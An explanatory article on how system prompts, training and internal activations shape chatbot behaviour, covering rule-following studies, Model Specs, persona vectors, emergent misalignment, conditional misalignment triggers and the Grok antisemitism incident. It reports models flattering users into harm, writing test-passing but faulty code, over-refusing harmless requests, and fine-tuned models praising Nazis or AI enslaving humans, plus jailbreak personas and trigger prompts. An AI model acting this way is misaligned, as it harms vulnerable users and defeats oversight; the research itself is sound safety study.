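Some of their results suggest that the training doesn't simply produce obedience. When they tested attempts to defeat safety training, they put the manipulative text in the system prompt, which had the highest rank, and the trained model still refused more often than the baseline. They don't explain why. The many refusals in the training examples may have taught the model to refuse more readily in general, and its extra refusals of innocent requests fit that explanation. But the manipulative text was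 blatant, and a mild request for warmth would give the model much less reason to refuse.

A developer can reduce the problem by giving some rules priority over both operator and user instructions. The model must then detect when an operator's instruction conflicts with a rule it may have learned only in training, not from the conversation.

### Rules that the model loses track of

An operator might add rules to make an affirming prompt safer, such as a rule to stop affirming when a user's health is at risk. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested how reliably models follow added rules. They took the prompt of a real adventure game and added between 1 and 20 simple rules, each requiring the model to produce certain text under a certain condition. The pass rates of all five models approached zero as the number of rules grew, even though the users didn't try to trick the models and the rules didn't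 conflict.

A model can keep most of its rules and still have a pass rate near zero. If 20 rules applied and the model kept each one 86 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would keep all 20 only about 5 per cent of the time. With 5 rules, it would keep them all 47 per cent of the time. In a collection of real prompts, Mu and colleagues found an average of 5.1 rules per prompt. They counted only rules that a model clearly either keeps or breaks, so the average excludes requests to be humorous or, presumably, warm.

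They also wrote 239 test messages for 14 prompts based on real products, some compatible with the prompt and some conflicting with it. Another 504 tests included examples of an unrelated task to distract the model. The table compares GPT-4o with o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering.

| Test | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages written for realistic prompts | 65.3% | 83.3% |
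| Conversations with distracting examples | 54.6% | 81.5% |
| Rules that users try to break | 91.7% | 93.5% |
| A game of extracting passwords | 85.6% | 84.7% |

Reasoning helped most when the model had to find the relevant rule among other material, but made little difference when it had to resist a user. Mu and colleagues also raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on the written messages from 47.3 to 66.9 per cent by giving it extra training on realistic prompts, including pairs of good and bad replies. These models are well over a year old, and newer ones may keep track of more rules.

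The distracting examples did more damage when they were spread over several turns, and the damage grew with their number. If a system prompt asks the model to be affirming, every warm reply adds an example of warmth to the conversation, but there are no examples of the model following a rule about health emergencies until the first emergency. After weeks of friendly replies, the model may therefore follow the request for warmth more reliably than the exception to it. This is only a plausible reading of the results, since Mu and colleagues didn't compare rules in this way.

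Other research on system prompts has produced conflicting results. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers. In some, a system prompt that stated certain values reduced unsafe replies. In others, models broke explicit rules, followed lower-ranked instructions more reliably than higher-ranked ones, or became harmful because of the system prompt alone.

The wording of a prompt is therefore weak evidence of how a product behaves, although regulators have begun to ask for it. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers give system prompts to evaluators, and United States procurement rules accept a disclosed prompt as evidence of political neutrality. Neumann and colleagues warn that relying on such documents could create a "false sense of control".

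### What developers let operators change

OpenAI's Model Spec sorts its rules by who may override them. The April 2025 version has four levels. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists some of the table's examples in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI calls the operator the "developer".

| Level | Who can override the rule | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platform | Neither operators nor users | Do not encourage self-harm |
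| Developer | Operators | Give information without regulated advice, such as medical advice |
| User | Operators and users | Support users in mental health discussions |
| Guideline | Operators and users, even by implication | Avoid swearing |

An operator can therefore choose a chatbot's persona and tone, restrict the subjects it discusses, and replace its default way of discussing mental health, but can't authorise it to encourage self-harm. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an update on 18 August 2026 that clarifies how a model should handle false or unsupported premises, among other changes, but mention no change to the ranking.

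Claude's constitution, Anthropic's equivalent document, gives operators similar freedom. They can give Claude another name and personality, limit it to certain tasks, and change many defaults if they have a plausible legitimate reason. But they can't turn Claude against users' basic interests. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere. It should also avoid manipulating them against their interests, and give basic safety information or point to emergency services when someone's life is at risk.

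Both documents describe intended behaviour. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI acknowledged that its deployed models didn't yet fully reflect the Spec. In March 2026 the company published a set of tests to measure the gap, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*.

### A wellness app

Suppose a wellness app has the system prompt "Always affirm the user's choices." A user writes that they haven't eaten for many days, feel faint and plan to keep fasting, and asks the app to be proud of them.

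Under the Model Spec, the operator's line is a legitimate choice of tone, but the ban on encouraging self-harm outranks it. A model might not classify the fast as self-harm, especially if the user calls it a cleanse. It would still have to try to prevent imminent real-world harm, a rule that Mowshowitz also lists outside the defaults for operators and users. If the user were a teenager, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) would give the model further reason for care through its principles for users aged 13 to 17, though these are written for ChatGPT.

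Anthropic's document leads to the same answer through different reasoning. A wellness company could well have an honest reason for wanting an encouraging assistant, so Claude should normally follow that instruction. But because the potential harm is so serious, Claude shouldn't assume the company meant it to encourage a customer towards collapse. Since the user's life may be at risk, Claude should also give safety information regardless of the system prompt.

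A good reply under either document would take the user's effort and feelings seriously, say clearly that continuing is dangerous, and urge them to get medical help now. It could still be warm, and would refuse only to affirm the choice. That refusal would violate the prompt's literal wording but probably not the operator's intent.

The case is harder if the user works up to a dangerous fast gradually. They might begin by skipping breakfast, which many healthy people do, and report a slightly longer fast each week. Affirming any one of these choices may seem harmless, but by the time the fast is dangerous, the model has already praised fasting many times. Neither document specifies when praise should stop, so the model has to judge the direction of the whole conversation.

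The operator could help by rewriting the line as "Be warm towards the user, but don't endorse choices that could harm their health," which leaves much less for the model to infer. The warmer prompt in the FIGS experiments worked similarly.

### Judging the reply instead of the request

Traditional refusal training teaches a model to either answer a request or refuse it. This works badly when the same question could come from a student or an attacker, or when part of the answer is safe. OpenAI's safe-completion training evaluates the reply instead. It penalises replies that break the safety policy, more heavily for more serious violations, and rewards the others for being helpful. It can also reward a refusal as helpful if the refusal gives a reason and offers a safe alternative.

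In principle, evaluating replies suits the wellness app better than refusal training does. The user hasn't asked for forbidden information, so a system that only classifies requests may not refuse, but one that evaluates replies can still flag "I'm so proud of you, keep going."

The scoring has to treat agreement as a possible harm. OpenAI developed the method largely for dual-use questions, such as those about biology or computer security, where the danger depends on how much detail a reply gives. Encouragement may contain no dangerous detail, so a grader that checks for instructions would give it a high safety score. A grader that is given only the last exchange would also miss that a user's fast has grown longer over weeks.

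The helpfulness score could also favour the wrong reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. A lenient grader might give a cheerful endorsement 0.9 on both, for a reward of 0.81. A kind but firm warning might score 1 for safety but only 0.7 for helpfulness, because it ignores the operator's instruction and disappoints the user, for a reward of 0.7. Training would then favour the endorsement. If the grader recognised the danger and gave the endorsement 0.2 for safety, the endorsement's reward would fall to 0.18.

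Safe completions can therefore address harm caused by agreeing with the user, but only if the safety policy names this harm and the training conversations include it. Those conversations would need affirming system prompts, users who want praise, and risks that build up over many turns. Training signals based on user approval could still push the model toward agreement, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

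### Asking for bad behaviour during training

A system prompt can also change what a model learns. In October 2025, two groups of researchers, with Daniel Tan and Nevan Wichers as lead authors, described inoculation prompting. This method is for training data that teaches something useful along with something unwanted. During training, the developer adds an instruction that explicitly asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction when the model is deployed.

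In a simple demonstration, Tan's group trained a model on replies that were both in Spanish and in capital letters. When the system prompt during training said the assistant always speaks Spanish, the trained model answered in capitalized English once that prompt was removed. Wichers's group applied the idea to code that passes the given tests but fails on other inputs. Asking for such code during training made the model less likely to write it later, without much loss of programming ability.

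The training loss may explain why this works. If a model would give a bad reply with probability 0.001, the loss −log p is about 6.9, and training changes the parameters to make the reply more likely. If an instruction to behave badly has raised the probability to 0.5, the loss is about 0.7, so the model has much less to learn, and it can connect what it does learn with the instruction. In terms of personas, a rude reply from an assistant told to be rude is weak evidence that the assistant is rude by nature.

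A developer whose training data includes sycophantic replies could apply this by adding "Flatter the user" to those examples, so that the model learns less flattery for conversations without that line. But an operator's prompt might contain a similar instruction, such as "always affirm the user's choices". If the model has learned to connect flattery with such instructions, the operator's prompt could bring it back, and tests without a system prompt would not reveal the problem. To check for this, the developer would have to test the finished model with many affirming prompts that it never saw in training.

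## Measurements inside the model

For each token it processes, a language model calculates a list of numbers, called activations, and revises them in every layer, or processing stage. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 4,096 activations per token in each layer. Unlike the model's parameters, activations change with the text. Researchers can record them to look for information that the reply doesn't reveal, such as whether a model that answered a harmful request had distinguished it from a harmless one.

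Developers rarely let outsiders record the activations of commercial models, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. An exception is a study of GPT-4o published by OpenAI.

### Finding a direction for a trait

A list of a model's activations can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases in the activations. A direction can represent a trait if moving the activations along it makes the model's replies show more of that trait. In 2025, Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic and colleagues introduced an automatic way to find such directions, which they called persona vectors. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait.

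Later studies follow much the same steps. For sycophancy, they would be:

1. Write pairs of opposing system prompts, one telling the model to flatter the user and the other telling it to be candid.
2. Put the same questions to the model under both prompts. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which covers 53 traits, uses 40 questions for each.
3. Have another language model score each reply for sycophancy from 0 to 100, and discard replies that don't fit their prompt. *Neural Transparency* (2025) keeps replies to the first kind of prompt if they score above 50, and replies to the second kind if they score below 50.
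4. Average the activations over the tokens of each reply, then over the replies in each group.
5. Subtract the candid group's average from the flattering group's average.

The result is the vector for sycophancy:

v = average activations (flattering replies) − average activations (candid replies)

The subtraction cancels out what the two groups share, such as their subject matter and grammar. If a model had only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) for flattering replies and (1, 1) for candid ones, v would be (2, 0). Only the first activation would be related to the trait.

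Researchers measure the trait in new text by scaling v to a length of 1 and taking its dot product with the activations. The result, called the projection, is how far the activations lie along the direction. They use steering, which adds a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes, to test whether the direction affects behaviour or is only correlated with it.

Researchers can also take the measurement before the reply begins. *Persona Matters* (2026) computes one version of its vectors at the last token of the prompt, after the model has processed the system prompt and the question. *Neural Transparency* uses directions for sycophancy and toxicity to warn people about the system prompts they write for their own chatbots. An operator could check an affirming instruction this way before launching a product.

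Such a check depends heavily on how the researchers pick the traits, write the contrasting prompts and instruct the judge. If the prompts for sycophancy also ask for enthusiasm, the direction will mix the two, and a cheerful but honest reply will look sycophantic. This would be a particular problem when testing a prompt that asks for warmth.

### How an instruction changes the calculation

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, give an exact description of what a passage in the prompt does to the activations at one token. Let a be the activations that enter a certain part of a layer when the instruction is absent, and a′ the activations when it is present. The difference, δ = a′ − a, is the instruction's effect at that point. The next step in the calculation multiplies the activations by a matrix of parameters, W. A model without the instruction would get the same result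 from this step if its matrix were

W × (I + δaᵀ / ‖a‖²)

where I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. The part in brackets turns a into a′, because aᵀa equals ‖a‖² and cancels the denominator, leaving a + δ. The instruction therefore acts like a temporary edit to the model's parameters, which lasts for one token and disappears when the operator removes the line.

Dherin and colleagues call the part in brackets the safety operator. It stretches the activation space in a single direction, that of δ, by the factor

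λ = (a′ · a) / ‖a‖² = (‖a′‖ / ‖a‖) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between a and a′. They treat λ as the strength of the instruction, with 1 meaning no effect. This works only if a and a′ are nearly parallel, which the researchers say is true in practice. If δ were at right angles to a, λ would be exactly 1 even though the instruction had changed the activations.

These quantities are all calculated at the last token of the user's message, so δ depends on the message as well as the instruction. The same instruction can have a large effect in one conversation and almost none in another.

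In a test on Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, adding one sentence that told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless and to refuse dangerous requests reduced its compliance with harmful requests from 26.5 to 13.8 per cent. It also increased the model's refusals of harmless requests from 11.6 to 19.6 per cent.

The researchers then searched for changes or additions to the sentence that would raise λ for harmful requests and keep it near 1 for harmless ones. When they gave little weight to keeping it near 1 for harmless requests, the model complied with under 2 per cent of harmful requests but refused more than half of the harmless ones. With intermediate weights, some versions improved both rates. The best of these lowered compliance with harmful requests by 3.9 percentage points and refusals of harmless requests by 4.0, but it consisted of numerical vectors that don't correspond to any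 words. The best version in more or less readable English lowered harmful compliance by 3.0 points and did not clearly change needless refusals.

These results are consistent with λ controlling the instruction's influence but don't prove it, because a search that changes λ also changes the activations in other ways. Of the 65 readable versions that improved both rates during development, only 31 did so on new requests. The algebra applies to any passage in a prompt, including a request for warmth, but Dherin and colleagues tested only safety instructions, in single exchanges with models of 1 billion and 4 billion parameters.

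### Distance from the assistant persona

Some system prompts give the model a character to play, as the folklore app does with Wren. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured what such prompts do to Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked 240 questions under each prompt, which produced 1,200 replies per role. They then averaged the activations from the replies that expressed a role to get that role's vector.

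The researchers then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from dramatic or fantastical characters, such as a bard, to sober professional ones, such as an evaluator or a consultant. The ordinary assistant, given no role, lay very near the professional end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the ordinary assistant's average activations minus their average across the roles.

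In one test, system prompts told the models to play characters willing to help with harmful requests. The models gave harmful replies in 65 to 89 per cent of cases, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent for the same kinds of question without a character. Steering the activations towards the assistant end made harmful replies much less common. The models mostly still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer.

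Another test used less blatant prompts. The model first received one of the 275 ordinary role prompts with an unrelated question, and then a harmful request. The further its first reply was from the assistant end, the more often it answered the harmful request. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52 depending on the model, which accounts for 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. The role also mattered, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful replies. First replies at the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones, so distance seems to make harmful replies possible without determining whether they happen.

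An affirming instruction may not move a model away from the assistant end. In Llama, "supportive" and "patient" were among the traits closest to the ordinary assistant. A request for warmth might instead move the activations along a different direction, such as one for sycophancy, while the model stays close to its usual persona. A monitor that measured only the Assistant Axis would then miss the change. This explanation would also fit the finding that models fine-tuned for warmth still refuse openly harmful requests, but Lu and colleagues didn't test affirming instructions.

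### Conversations that cause drift

Models can also move along the axis without being given a role. Lu and colleagues gave the model they were testing no system prompt and had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested model stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted away when the user discussed emotional problems as if in therapy or pressed it about its own nature and awareness.

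The user's latest message predicted the position of the next reply well, accounting for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation, but it predicted the change from the previous reply poorly. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mainly on the latest message rather than on the model's previous position. This would differ from the mixture account, in which every leading turn adds to the effect of the earlier ones. But the messages in a drifting conversation tend to resemble one another, so the latest message also carries information about the earlier ones. Researchers could separate the effect of the latest message from that of the earlier ones by sending the same final message after different conversations.

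In one case study, Qwen affirmed a simulated user's growing belief in a new theory of AI consciousness, even after the user mentioned that relatives were worried. In another, a user in emotional distress became attached to Llama, which eventually endorsed a statement about wanting to leave the world. Both models moved away from the assistant end as the conversations went on.

To prevent drift, the researchers set a minimum value τ for the projection. If v is the axis, scaled to a length of 1, and h is the activations, they replace h with

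h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

If the projection is 3 and the minimum is 5, the formula adds 2v to bring it up to 5. If the projection is already above 5, nothing changes. Applying this limit in several layers cut harmful replies to the role-playing attacks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores on tests of maths, knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the minimum by their results on the same tests, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere. When they replayed the case studies with the limit in place, Qwen's replies stopped encouraging the delusion, and Llama's replies acknowledged the user's distress and suggested contact with other people.

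These conversations used simulated users. The models were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones and didn't reason before answering.

### How much of the axis comes from pretraining

Google has released the pretrained version of Gemma 2 27B, so Lu and colleagues could look for the same structure before post-training. They ran the assistant version's replies through the pretrained model and recorded its activations. The main directions were nearly identical in the two models, which shows that the pretrained model already distinguishes the roles in a similar way. Because both models processed the same text, the result doesn't show that the pretrained model would play the roles similarly when generating its own replies.

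For more direct evidence, the researchers took the axis from the assistant versions of Gemma and a Llama model, added it to the activations of the pretrained versions, and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". The completions more often described therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often people with a religious or spiritual purpose. Post-training therefore seems to build the assistant partly from human characters the model learned in pretraining, and harmful characters could have the same origin.

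### Insecure code and the "toxic persona"

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code as the answers. The model then gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. Some of these answers praised Nazis or claimed that AI should enslave humans. Broad misbehaviour caused by narrow training is called emergent misalignment. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1, and *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment also fell in Qwen models with up to 397 billion parameters, so the effect isn't confined to small models. Models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests.

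In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in GPT-4o's activations, which they could record because they worked at OpenAI. They used a sparse autoencoder, so they did not have to choose traits in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by combining a few directions at a time from a large dictionary. The paper calls these directions features. Its autoencoder had 2.1 million of them, learned from GPT-4o's activations on some of the model's pretraining text.

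The researchers compared the average strength of each feature before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features that had increased most. Ten had particularly strong effects. Strengthening them made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening them made the fine-tuned models behave better. To interpret these features, the researchers searched public collections of web text and chatbot conversations for the passages that activated them most.

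The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm or satirical bad advice. The toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in their main set of experiments. Its activation also rose when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples were bad, even though the model did not yet give any misaligned answers in the usual test.

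Prompts can activate these features without any fine-tuning. The toxic persona feature was strongly active on prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards by giving it a persona, and three of the sarcasm features were most active on instructions to be a sarcastic assistant. The model uses the same features for certain characters in its pretraining text, so of all the internal measurements, these come closest to showing how a system prompt and training data combine. But these instructions asked openly for a character or a tone, and Wang and colleagues didn't test a mild request to be affirming.

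The evidence for the link to pretraining is also incomplete. Wang and colleagues suggest, as a "plausible" explanation, that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens bad personas the model learned in pretraining. Their evidence shows that a feature that responds to dubious characters also affects malicious replies. It can't show which documents gave rise to the feature, or that the model would lack it if the developer had removed the villains' speeches from the pretraining data. They interpreted the feature using passages from a public collection, not from the text used to train the autoencoder.

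Two other findings support a role for pretraining. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained Qwen model on insecure code, with no post-training in between, and found emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the pretrained model's activations on the test questions alone to partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers after narrow fine-tuning. They could also do this with activations from the assistant version, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning. Neither study removed any pretraining text, so neither can trace the behaviour to particular documents.

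### Harmless instructions that bring the behaviour back

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether mixing the bad examples with plenty of good ones would solve the problem. They trained models on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary helpful conversation. The models seemed almost entirely well behaved until the researchers added a system prompt that asked for answers in the format of a Python string, a way of writing text inside a program.

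| Model | Misaligned answers, no system prompt | Misaligned answers, Python format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |

The added prompt resembled the conditions under which the models had learned to write bad code, but it did not ask for bad behaviour. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes containing poison, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip, but never to the same remark about a road trip.

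Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, which asks for the unwanted behaviour during training. It prevented misalignment in the usual tests, but system prompts similar in form to the training instruction, even some with the opposite meaning, could bring it back. An affirming instruction could also act as a trigger if it resembled the context of bad examples in the training data. The experiments don't show how common such triggers are in commercial models, where bad examples are probably rarer and more varied.

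### Recognising harm and refusing

Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) linked refusal in safety-trained models to a single direction in the models' activations, according to *Minionese* (2026). Later work complicates this finding. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found that their directions were often quite different, with some pairs almost at right angles. Steering with the different directions had much the same effect, though, and refusals of harmful and harmless requests increased together. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found families of directions, spanning up to five dimensions, that control refusal.

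In at least some guardrail failures, the model internally represents a request as harmful but answers it anyway. *Minionese* summarises experiments by Zhao and colleagues, published as *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, that found one direction in the model's activations for harmfulness, at the end of the user's instruction, and another for refusal, at the tokens just after it. Some attacks suppressed the refusal while the activations still marked the request as harmful. Nobody has made the same measurement for a long, affirming conversation in which the user never makes an openly harmful request.

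### Harmful support from a model that still refuses

A model can respond harmfully to vulnerable users and still do well on a standard refusal test. Chia, Wong and Pan (2026), in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering*, showed this by steering three small models along up to eight directions at once. Each direction represented a harmful way of responding to someone in crisis, such as validating emotions without guidance, reinforcing paranoia or romanticising loss. Adding so many directions can make a model incoherent, so they first removed the parts of each direction that fell outside the model's usual range of activations.

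They tested the models on 112 conversations of 20 turns, 62 of which involved a crisis such as suicidal thoughts or severe anxiety. The user's turns were successive sentences from real posts, so they didn't depend on the model's replies. An automated judge scored each reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). The table shows results for the milder of two steering settings, along with the rate of unsafe replies to AdvBench, the set of openly harmful requests.

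| Model | Crisis score, before and after | Coherence out of 100, before and after | Unsafe on AdvBench, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 3.7 → 2.6 | 92.9 → 81.1 | 0.19% → 0.38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1 → 3.0 | 95.0 → 92.0 | 5.38% → 0.77% |
| Qwen3 14B | 4.6 → 2.4 | 98.0 → 78.1 | 0.38% → 0.58% |

Llama's result is the most convincing because its replies stayed almost as coherent as before. Validation without guidance, the trait closest to how an affirming chatbot would probably fail, rose from 15 to 52 per cent on the researchers' scale. A company that relied on AdvBench would have concluded that the steered Llama was safer than the original.

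One of the eight traits may have raised the refusal scores on AdvBench, because its description includes repeatedly telling a person in crisis that the model can't help. Chia and colleagues didn't separate this effect from the others. They also relied on automated judges and say that people should check the ratings.

They next tried to protect users with a system prompt. They had GPT-4o write 10 candidates, then improved them over 10 rounds by combining and altering the highest-scoring ones. On 60 conversations with a steered Llama, the best prompt raised the average score from 2.43 to 2.88. Three general safety prompts scored 2.38, 2.62 and 2.66, so one did slightly worse than no prompt. The unsteered model had averaged 4.1 on the full set of conversations, which suggests that the best prompt recovered only about a quarter of the loss.

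The comparison was a hard test of the protective prompt, because the steering pushed the activations towards harmful support throughout the reply. An affirming line in a system prompt probably has a much weaker effect, so a protective line beside it might do better, but Chia and colleagues didn't test the two together. If the tendency towards harmful support comes from the model's training, however, it will be present in every reply, much like the steering, and an operator shouldn't expect a protective line to restore the behaviour of a safer model.

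## Three public failures and the evidence about their causes

Researchers can rewrite an open-weight model's prompt, record its activations or retrain it, but when a commercial chatbot fails in public, outsiders usually have only screenshots, the company's explanation and whatever they can reproduce before the company changes the product. In 2025, xAI's Grok posted praise for Adolf Hitler, an update made GPT-4o flatter users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it, and ChatGPT encouraged journalists to injure themselves in a ritual. In the first two cases, people quickly blamed a line in the system prompt, and each company later gave a different cause.

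### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Users of the social network X can tag @grok in a thread, and it posts a public reply. xAI trains the model and writes its system prompt, so the company is both developer and operator.

On Friday 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved @grok "significantly". By the following Tuesday, the account was singling out people with Jewish surnames, naming Hitler as the right person to deal with them and embracing the name "MechaHitler" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Some users also got it to write violent sexual fantasies about a real person. In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), sixteen members of Congress told Musk that the chatbot had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

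In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit that told the chatbot how to respond on a political topic, and it began publishing the system prompts. Outsiders could therefore examine the prompt when Grok failed again in July. They found that xAI had added a line on Sunday 6 July telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* reports that xAI removed the line on Tuesday 8 July. The removal made the line look responsible for the July failure.

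xAI gave a different explanation on the night of 11 July, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the chatbot had unexpectedly added a set of outdated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours, so until about 3 p.m. the next day. xAI said it had used "multiple ablations and experiments" to trace the behaviour to three lines:

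- One told the bot that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Another read: "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response."
- The last began: "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging".

According to xAI, these lines led the bot to put engaging the user ahead of its core values and to reinforce any leaning the user had already shown, including hate speech earlier in the thread. The lines about tone and engagement are ordinary affirming instructions, and an operator could put either in a shopping assistant's prompt without expecting harm.

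The independent researcher Simon Willison had first guessed on his blog (*14 posts tagged "grok"*) that the published lines about political incorrectness and media bias were at fault. After xAI's statement, he noted that the lines it blamed were missing from the prompts the company had published, so even careful tests of the published file would have used the wrong text.

### What a prompt ablation can establish

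If r is the rate of bad replies, a prompt ablation estimates

effect of a line = r(whole prompt) − r(prompt without that line)

A line with a large effect is a cause in a practical sense, since deleting it prevents many of the failures.

These effects don't show what share of the failures each line caused. The table gives invented failure rates for a prompt with a line about tone and a line about engagement.

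| How the lines combine | Neither line | Tone only | Engagement only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They reinforce each other | 0.1% | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Either one is enough | 0.1% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If the lines reinforce each other, deleting either one lowers the rate by 9 percentage points, even though the two together added only 9.9. If either line is enough to produce the effect, deleting just one changes nothing, and a tester who removes one line at a time will wrongly conclude that neither contributes. The remedy is to test combinations of lines. Three lines make eight versions of the prompt, which is manageable, but 30 suspect lines would make over a billion.

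The result also depends on the threads used in the test. An instruction to reflect the tone of a post can only do this kind of damage when the post is hateful, so a test on friendly threads would make the prompt look harmless. Catching rare failures also takes many replies. If one reply in 1,000 is bad, a batch of 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of containing no bad replies.

xAI published no threads, failure rates or number of replies, and it didn't explain whether it had tested the lines separately or together. Its statement also blames an instruction to "follow the tone and context", in quotation marks, though none of the three listed lines contains those words. This may be a loose paraphrase, but nobody outside the company can check it against the full prompt. And xAI had an interest in the answer, because stray instructions are less embarrassing than a badly trained model and much quicker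 to fix.

Still, some outside evidence supports xAI's explanation. The worst posts came while the update was live. People can also use Grok privately, which allows a rough comparison, and Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *No, Grok, No* that by all reports only the public version had gone wrong. If both versions ran the same model, something in the public account's instructions or surroundings was necessary for the failure. That could have been the three lines, but it could also have been the other people's posts that the account reads, or the users competing to provoke it.

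The screenshots are less reliable evidence than they look. Mowshowitz warns that messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so a reply that seems unprovoked may have been a response to them. People also share the most shocking replies, and nobody published how many replies Grok wrote in total during the 16 hours.

At least one post doesn't fit xAI's timing. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) reports that on 5 July, Grok wrote that Jewish people "dominate leadership" in Hollywood studios. This was two days before the update and a day before xAI added the published line, so neither can explain it. Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange, in which the user asked whether a particular group ran Hollywood. A single answer to a leading question is much less than what happened on 8 July, but it suggests that Grok could already be led into antisemitic claims, either because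 of whatever Musk had announced on 4 July or because of an older weakness.

xAI's description of the instructions as outdated raises another question. Presumably the company had used them before. If it had, and there was no similar outbreak, then the lines weren't enough to cause one by themselves, and something else had changed in the meantime. The statement doesn't give the dates when the instructions were in use or the model they were written for.

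### Whether the model was to blame

xAI said the root cause was "independent of the underlying language model", a claim quoted in *Elon Musk's AI Company Apologizes Over Chatbot Grok's 'Horrific' Antisemitic Posts*. On a narrow reading, this means that the update changed some code and instructions and left the model's parameters alone, which may well be true. Even that isn't certain. Czopek identifies the model as Grok 3, which Grok 4 replaced on 9 July. But Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, thought that the faulty update was probably a "soft launch" of Grok 4, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*.

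If xAI meant that the model made no difference, the claim is wrong. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so the July content had to come from the posts in the thread, search results, or the model's training. In the May episode, by contrast, the altered prompt specified the political topic.

Some of Grok's antisemitic content came from X. CBS News reports that users noticed Grok apparently drawing on far-right troll accounts. Grok wrote several times that it had misidentified a woman it was attacking, then continued making antisemitic comments about her supposed name, sometimes in the same conversation. But copying from the thread can't explain everything. Engadget reports that some replies contained Nazi references nobody had asked for. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* reports that the historian Angus Johnston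 also rejected the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok. A model can't recognize a surname as Jewish, attach a neo-Nazi catchphrase to it and keep writing in the same style unless it has learned from text of that kind.

Mark Riedl, a professor of computing at Georgia Tech, made this point to CNN (Morrow and Eadicicco, *Grok's antisemitic outbursts reflect a problem with AI chatbots*). Jesse Glass of Decide AI, which trains language models, went further and said that Grok appeared to have been trained "disproportionately" on such material. We can't conclude that from the posts, because in the 4chan experiments a model trained on more hateful text ended up less toxic after further training. None of the experts CNN consulted had direct knowledge of how xAI trains its models.

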